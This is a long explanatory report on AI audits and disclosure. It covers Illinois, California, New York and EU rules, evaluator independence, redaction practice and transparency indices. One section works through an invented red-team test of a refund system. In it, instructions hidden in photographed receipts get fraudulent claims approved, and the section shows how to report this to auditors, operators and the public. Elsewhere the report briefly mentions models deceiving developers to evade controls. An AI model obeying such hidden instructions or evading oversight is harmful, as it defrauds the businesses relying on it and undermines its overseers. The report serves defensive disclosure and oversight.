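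The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each developer must write its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering a list of required subjects, and then follow it. The auditor can therefore find that a company broke its own rules, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether those rules were strict enough. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit includes an assessment of the developer's internal controls. The auditor must check whether the company appointed senior people to implement the framework and gave them real power, which is the closest the law comes to requiring a named owner.

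The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement. The section does not settle who decides what is reasonably necessary, so a developer and its auditor could disagree about, for example, whether the auditor needs the model's weights.

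Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the state of its internal controls;
- the people who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
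- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, objects that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law leaves more than a year for one to develop, but it requires experience with frontier safety specialists, who are in short supply.

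California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, neither of which requires any company to have an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Mondaq explains that this means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the retailer hired someone to check its roster purely for its own purposes, the audit would probably not be covered.

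Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, how to remedy any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the limits of the audit. It must end with a signed and dated statement of compliance. Licensed accountants count as meeting some of these requirements because their board supervises them.

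SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, called independent verification organisations. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This gives companies a reason to pay for audits, and possibly to look for a lenient auditor, which makes the independence rules more important.

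On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 gave the state until January 2029 to set up the registry. Mondaq's article gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new registry deadline, so auditors should check the order itself.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

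At the federal level, the main commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the National Law Review describes it, the accord has four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

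Board oversight could help when a safety problem would delay a profitable product, because the report reaches people other than the managers responsible for the launch. But the accord does not define independence, set qualifications or tests, require publication, or impose penalties. A company could meet its wording with a brief review by a friendly consultant, or with something close to AAL-3, and outsiders might be unable to tell which. The signatories left open whether to turn the steps into law later.

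Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could question a decision to release a model before the company acts on it, while a yearly auditor reads about it afterwards. This resembles the ongoing oversight of AAL-3, but only if evaluators may examine any part of the company and not just the projects it shows them. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook, so rotating them would be sensible.

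In his order, Newsom asked experts whether to embed verification organisations at frontier laboratories. He also asked them to consider independent verification of companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Their recommendations were due at the governor's office by 16 November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* raises the further question of what should count as an adequate audit.

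Six days before that deadline, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement its frontier AI law. It concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report is separate from the advice that Newsom requested, although it deals with some of the same questions.

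### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluator may find a serious flaw and be unable to tell anyone. METR ran this risk with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve METR's text. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signers also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If one group softened its findings, another could contradict it.

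The companies' position is harder to establish. A column in Financial Express reports that Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. But it also accuses both companies of wanting to decide what the public learns. The best evidence will be the wording of their contracts, especially any clause that lets the company approve or delay a report.

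Companies have a case for some control over what is published. A report that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards would help criminals, and an evaluator can get facts wrong. Under the column's proposal, companies could correct errors and point out security risks, while the evaluator would control the technical conclusions. If they disagreed about what was too dangerous to publish, an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, give the reasons for any redactions and note any material disagreement. This is a good division because a report can usually omit the steps of an attack and still state that it worked.

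Illinois gives the developer more power than that. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the law allows redactions in their copy too. That section of the law has no procedure for an auditor to appeal if they believe the developer redacted something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret.

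An evaluator who depends on the company for work would still be under pressure even with full editorial control. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would make evaluators less likely to lose income over a harsh report, but the company could still refuse to invite them back, so a legal right of access matters as much as the source of the fee.

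Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations that commission an assessment only to comply with the law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But Bauer-Kahan fears that without strong legal requirements, companies will test their models mainly for show. If evaluators shared their results, as Siegel-Singh suggests, other evaluators could see how thorough the work was, which would help with both problems.

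## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A provider can disclose the same fact in different detail to different audiences, for example by giving a regulator the exact figure, a customer a rough one and everyone else nothing. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* takes this approach to each item of information about a model.

### One form for three readers

Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, can use the form to describe a model to those who supervise it or build on it. In the refund example, the laboratory would fill in the form. Each item has boxes for three readers: the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, the national authorities, and "downstream providers" such as the software firm. The table shows how some of the items would look for an invented model. Training compute is the number of calculations used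 to train the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | About 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 120 days, with the hardware used | 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
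| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Languages and regions in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest input the model accepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The form gives no reasons for the grading, but most of it fits what each reader has to do. The software firm needs the maximum input size to know whether a long complaint will fit. A national authority checking a recruitment program can usually manage without the exact compute of the model inside it. The entry on languages is harder to defend, because only the authorities receive the description of the languages in the training data, and a company planning to sell a refund system in Poland has an obvious use for it.

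Rounding protects a figure only if readers cannot work it out from the other items. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵.

A national authority that knows only the range of parameters and the rounded number of tokens could use this rule to place the compute between about 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵, a much narrower range than the order of magnitude given in its copy. The software firm cannot do the same because it has neither the compute figure nor the amount of data. The rule does not hold for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, but anyone planning a graded disclosure should try this kind of calculation on it first.

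The laboratory should give the software firm the items meant for it without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its items only if it asks, and national authorities must ask through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what the office or authority strictly needs at the time. The introductory note to the *Transparency Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that contains the form, adds that recipients must keep the information confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

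### The law behind the form

The form is one way to comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, which already applies to new models, unlike the postponed high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, with at least the information listed in Annex XI. It must give companies that build on the model at least the information listed in Annex XII. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only that summary has to be public, although the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) encourages providers to consider publishing more.

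Providers of free and open-source models that publish the weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from the duties under both annexes. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models that could cause large-scale harm. Exempt providers must still publish the training summary.

*Annex XI* adjusts its requirements to the model's size and risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use among them. The annex's second section applies only to models with systemic risk. The form omits that section, which the code covers in a separate chapter on safety and security.

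The form and Annex XII differ slightly. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the things a downstream provider must receive, while the form gives only a range for the number of parameters. A laboratory could defend the range because Article 53 protects trade secrets, but according to the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The difference matters little to the software firm, because mistaking 73 billion parameters for 90 billion would not change how the model judges refund claims.

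Test results matter much more to the firm. Article 53 requires the authorities' file to include them, but Annex XII does not mention them and the form has no field for them, so the firm has to ask. Companies that sign the code promise to give downstream providers any further information those providers need to understand the model's abilities and limits, subject to trade secrets, and must normally supply it within 14 days. The firm can use the same promise to ask about Polish. The retailer has no such right because it only runs the finished system, so it should have the firm ask.

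### What California and New York make public

American state laws on frontier AI rely more on publication. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define "large frontier developers" as the Illinois audit law does and give lighter duties to frontier developers with less revenue. The table compares the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) with two sections of the New York law, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Reporting* (2026).

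| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Public | By the time the model is released | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | State | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
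| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | Same |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | State | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |

The framework describes how the developer deals with ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording could give its regulators a better argument against a vague framework.

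A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model must include the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They may put all of this in a system card. A retailer could learn from such a report that a model supports Polish, but not how often it makes mistakes in Polish.

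Both states exempt incident reports from public records law, so the public will not see them. Each state will produce a yearly summary with the companies' details removed, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but neither reporting section requires them to tell their customers about an incident, so an operator that wants to be told has to get that requirement into its contract.

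The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), deaths or injuries after someone steals or alters a model's weights, and deaths or injuries after a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Based on the public facts, the access to the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified.

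Summaries of risks from internal use are also confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the California bill would have made assessments of those risks public, and the bill's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also allows the state to demand further reports or publications, including information after an incident.

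Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. New York is setting up bodies to do the checking. The Paypers (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's AI office review companies' frameworks, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a team of lawyers and others who will enforce the law.

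### What developers may black out

The two states allow the same redactions in published documents. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. As in Illinois, the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

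Neither section specifies when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer could delete the full text while the model is still in use. An earlier New York text, *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required developers to keep the full text for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The governor signed the final version, with the shorter rule, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies that sign the EU code keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. A careful developer would follow the longest of these periods, since somebody may sue over a model years after its release.

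Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This matters when developers redact. If a company publishes nine reassuring results and blacks out the tenth, the page as a whole may be misleading even if every remaining sentence is true.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies usually justify withholding information by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, help attackers, leak test questions or compromise privacy. Each reason can justify keeping something from the public, but it may not apply to an operator or an auditor.

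**Trade secrets.** A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it. The laboratory can reasonably keep its weights, training methods and exact mix of data from the public. But error rates, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, give away no trade secrets. Publishing the 24% error rate for Polish claims might reduce the software firm's sales, but only because customers would know about a real fault.

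The retailer does not need the training methods, so the laboratory may withhold them. It does need the test results and limits, and if these reveal something commercially sensitive, the retailer can sign a confidentiality agreement. An auditor may have to accept a ban on copying but still needs to see the evidence. Similarly, EU law lets the authorities obtain even trade secrets under Article 53 but requires them to keep those secrets confidential.

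**Help to attackers.** Suppose the software firm finds a sentence that makes Planner approve any claim. Publishing it would help fraudsters immediately and customers hardly at all, but the firm can still publish how often the attack worked. Companies can also describe real misuse without explaining how to do it. Allison-Hope and Wallace point to a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described threats it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes such cases so that governments and security teams can recognise similar ones.

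An operator has a stronger claim than the public to the details of an attack because it is the one being attacked. It needs to know what kind of message to look for and what to do until the repair arrives, but it seldom needs the attack's exact wording. An auditor needs the wording too, to check that the attack worked as often as the firm reports and that the repair stops it. This reason for secrecy weakens with time, and the firm can usually publish the details after a retest shows that the repair works and after customers have installed it.

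**Leaked test questions.** If a developer publishes its test, the questions and answers may end up in the training data of a later model, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, and its successor is no better but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. The successor's expected score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 100% = 92%. Expected errors fall from 100 to 80, and the company may announce a 20% reduction in errors that is due entirely to memorisation.

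This is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but the developer can still publish their number, subject and scoring rule, along with a few samples that it then drops from the test. The retailer should also get only samples, because questions it types into a live system may reach the provider's logs and, from there, its training data. The retailer will learn more from its own past claims anyway. An auditor must see the real questions, since using a test that is too easy is one of the simplest ways to make a model look good.

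**Privacy.** The firm's test claims come from real customers, with names, addresses and photographs. The public does not need them. Deleting the names may not be enough, because a neighbour could recognise someone from a complaint about size 50 wedding shoes. Very small groups in a table of results can also identify people, so the firm should merge them with others and note that it did.

Privacy is the only one of the four reasons for withholding that applies almost as strongly to the retailer as to the public. The claims came from other shops' customers, who never agreed to let this retailer read their letters. The retailer doesn't need the claims if it gets the error rates. An auditor checking whether the firm labelled the claims correctly has to read some of them, but can read a random sample on the firm's premises, with names replaced by codes. The California and New York laws do not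 list privacy as a ground for redaction, so a developer there would have to rely on the ground of complying with another law.

### One test report in three versions

Suppose the software firm tests the refund system against hidden instructions and finds a weakness. It should write the fullest version first and then remove details for the other readers, because three reports written separately will soon disagree. All the details below are invented. The auditor's version reads:

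> From 21 to 23 September 2026, we sent 2,000 fraudulent claims to refund system 3.1, each with a hidden instruction to approve it. We used 40 hiding methods, with 50 claims for each. All filters were on. The system approved ten claims (0.5%), all with the instruction hidden in a photographed receipt. That method worked in 20% of attempts (95% interval 11% to 33%). Folder A contains the claims, including the ten receipts. Folder B contains the traces, and the settings copied from the logs. Folder C contains two earlier runs that we stopped because of a software fault. Our own engineers ran the test, and their names are in folder D. The head of product read this report before approving the release on 25 September. You may repeat any part of the test on our copy of the system.

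An auditor can use the folders to check whether the software fault was real or the firm stopped two runs because they were going badly. The auditor can also apply the calculation for error-free samples to the 39 methods that failed. After 50 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on a method's success rate is still about 5.8%.

The operator's version leaves out the receipts, traces and names, and adds instructions:

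> In September 2026, our own engineers tested refund system 3.1 with 2,000 fraudulent claims containing hidden instructions, using 40 methods 50 times each. The system approved 10 of the 50 claims that hid the instruction in a photographed receipt, and none of the others. All filters were on during the test, so they should stay on. Until you install version 3.2, a clerk should read every claim with a photographed receipt before the system pays it. Please do not share this description outside your company. If you suspect an attack, please call our duty engineer at any hour.

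The retailer can follow this advice without the ten receipts, and the firm has a good reason to withhold them. If the firm shared them with 200 customers and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the retailer wants to know whether its own filter would block the receipts, the firm can run the test.

The public version removes the method:

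> In September 2026, our engineers tested refund system 3.1 against 40 ways of hiding instructions in customers' claims, with all filters on. The system approved 10 of 2,000 fraudulent claims. All 10 used the same method, which the engineers tried 50 times. We have told the shops that use this version how to protect themselves. We are withholding the method because describing it would help fraudsters. We will review this decision on 1 December 2026.

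The public version has to say that one method succeeded in 10 out of 50 attempts, even though it can't name the method. The overall figure, "blocks 99.5% of attacks", is true but badly misleading on its own. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster who sent ten claims would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one approved. With photographed receipts, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Publishing this result carries some risk, because fraudsters will know that one method works well and may look for it. The firm can reduce that risk by warning its customers first and publishing a few weeks later.

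The firm should record why it removed each detail, who decided and when the next review is due. The auditor should get this list with all three versions, and check that neither shorter version makes the system look safer than the full report does.

### When more information makes a report worse

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft for testing, advises companies to disclose only "material" information, rather than everything that is not dangerous, and warns that long reports can obscure it. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Under this definition, a company can fail its readers even when it publishes a material fact, if that fact is buried in a long report.

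A system card of 30,700 words, the average that Campsie and colleagues found, takes more than two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Few shop managers will read it, and those who do may remember the wrong things. A parameter count, for example, looks precise and important but has no information about refunds. Another of the organisation's publications, *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, calls transparency "performative" if companies disclose information that readers cannot interpret, and recommends plain-language examples. The disclosure recommendations also advise companies to explain the numbers they publish, since a figure may not be material by itself.

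The draft includes a table that matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. Here are three of its rows:

| Report | Widely used by | Often used by | Used by some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | Regulators; business customers and developers; insurers; safety researchers | Investors; civil society and workers | None listed |
| Incident reports | Regulators; business customers and developers; insurers; safety researchers | None listed | Investors; civil society and workers |
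| Voluntary reports on AI governance | Civil society and workers | Investors; business customers and developers; safety researchers | Regulators; insurers |

Partnership on AI presents the table as a general analysis, and some of its ratings are debatable. For example, a consumer group would have good reason to read an incident report about a system that had wrongly denied refunds to hundreds of customers. The table also has no column for auditors, which is understandable in advice on corporate reporting. But a company that used the table to plan all its documents would have nothing ready for auditors.

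Another weakness of materiality is that the company has to guess what its readers will decide. The error rate for Polish claims is immaterial to a retailer with shops only in Britain, but becomes material if the retailer considers opening one in Poland. The retailer could look up the figure if the company had left it out of a short report but kept it in a longer one, whereas if the company had dropped it altogether, the retailer might not know to ask about it.

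The risk of overloading readers is a good reason to write a short summary with the worst findings at the top, and separate versions for different readers, but not to delete the full report, because readers can skip pages they do not need. An auditor in particular should receive what the company considered immaterial, since the auditor may have to check that judgement.

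## Measuring how much developers disclose

In a transparency index, researchers ask many companies the same questions and publish the answers side by side. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have done this since 2023 for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. The laboratory's model in the refund example is a foundation model.

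### How statements become a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers disclose using 100 indicators, such as "capabilities taxonomy". Each is a yes-or-no question worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

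Wan and colleagues first decided what to ask companies. In 2023 and 2024, a company earned the point for disclosing capabilities if it gave "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". The researchers came to think that phrases as broad as "text generation" were not useful to readers. For 2025, they required a list of the capabilities that the company had specifically optimised during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A firm that wants a model to judge refund claims, for example, would like to know that the model it may be buying was trained mainly to write code. Outside reviewers commented on the new indicators, and companies received an example of a satisfactory answer for each.

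The team then asked each of 23 companies for a report on its most important model. Seven agreed. The team wrote the reports itself for six others it considered too important to leave out, using their websites, model cards and papers. It did not score the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses.

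Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Every company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to reply, which often led to long exchanges by email and in meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the exchange.

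Seven of the 13 companies earned the point for the capabilities taxonomy. The scores for related indicators imply that these were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the six that did not earn it. Those six tended to list what their models were good at without explaining which of those abilities they had deliberately trained.

### The 2025 results

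| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Index team |
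| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Index team |

The average score for 2025 is 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the index's website gives as 41. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition, and without it the average would be 36.

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points for its size, content and accessibility, and eight of the 13 earned none. At most two companies, IBM and possibly Writer, disclosed the mix of languages in their data, so a retailer with customers in Poland couldn't find out how much Polish most of these models were trained on. Scores were also low for how much people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects on users and the economy (29%). Only IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) disclosed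 what their models had cost to build.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while a report of its risks could be used in a lawsuit. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score might come from memorization. Six companies published no procedure for numbering and retiring versions, which an operator needs to plan for a change of model. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes.

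The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers may ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks. But four companies are too few to establish a rule, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Companies that let anyone download their models' weights also don't necessarily explain how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and all three scored below average.

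### Why the fall from 58 is not like for like

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the new results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The fall alone does not show that transparency declined, because the test had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were reworked from old ones and 55 were new. Several became stricter, like the capabilities taxonomy, but a few became easier, such as one that now required companies to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them.

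The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5, which pulled the overall figure down. The nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49 on average, a drop of six points rather than the overall 17. That comparison is also uneven, because all nine wrote their own reports in 2024, while the index team wrote the reports for two of them in 2025. The team's reports scored about half as much on average as the companies' own. Mistral, which had the largest fall, had also switched its main model from one that anyone could download to one that it did not release for download.

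The strongest evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of processors it used, but for its newer model it gave the type and the total hours, not the number. Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how common such reversals were.

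Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025. However, IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points on a mostly harder test, so they probably disclosed more. It is fair to conclude that several of the largest developers became more secretive, but nobody knows how much transparency fell across the industry.

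In July 2026, the website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Its scores describe models that the companies chose in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so a buyer should not apply the scores to the models on sale in autumn 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires a public summary of it.

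### What 30 agents' documents leave out

The Transparency Index covers models, but many operators buy agents. Staufer and colleagues compiled an index of 30 agents and tried to fill in 45 fields for each, including its price, legal owner, approval rules and safety tests. They used public sources and tried some products through demonstrations, but did not test how any of them behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to correct the results, and 23% replied, though only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

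With so few corrections, some gaps in the index may exist because the search missed information. The Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search on the six companies that had not sent reports. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers did better than the agent on eight.

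Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of their 1,350 fields, or 17%. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty, or 56%. If both counts follow the same rule, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were empty, or 8%. The researchers searched for both kinds of information, so overlooked documents are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The companies evidently knew how to document a product but wrote much less about its safety. Platforms for business users left 66% of the safety fields empty, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

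Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues count two elsewhere in the paper, so the number may depend on what qualifies.) The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents came with published scores for how well they performed tasks.

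Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. A customer who logs in may well find a stop button, but a buyer comparing products before purchase cannot count on one. IBM earned 95 points for its Granite model, and a buyer who assumed that score applied to all of IBM's products might not think to ask how to stop its agents.

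### AI incidents in securities filings

Both indices depend on what companies choose to publish. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have less choice because they must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Their annual report, Form 10-K, must describe the most significant risks to the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete filings can lead to penalties, lawsuits or criminal charges. One might therefore expect to find AI failures described in these reports.

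Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether listed American companies disclosed AI incidents in their filings. They started with the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that draws on media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events over the following 12 months, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

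| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other direct legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had serious financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, wrote off about $304 million when it closed a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. Others involved lawsuits or investigations. By contrast, companies identified none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content in their filings, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

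The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one or the other in the remaining 194. For example, a company whose chatbot gave a customer false information might have warned investors about AI and privacy. An investor could learn from that warning that the company considered AI risky, but not that anything had gone wrong.

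The count of seven is uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the legal-consequence row, so Chincholikar and Chawla put the true figure at between five and seven. Their search may also have missed some disclosures. To check, they read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents, 20 from each of the last two rows, and found no new disclosures. But finding none among 20 incidents is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. In the much larger group with general language, that rate would mean as many as 39 missed disclosures. Even then, about 85% of the incidents would have gone unreported in these filings.

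None of this shows that a company broke the law. Companies have to tell investors what is material to them, and a chatbot's mistake may cost a company the size of Alphabet almost nothing. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, and all the incidents in the database were already public. The sample is also narrow. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study leaves out private companies. It also leaves out failures that never reached the press, so it can't show whether companies disclose those more or less often.

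### What a score cannot tell a buyer

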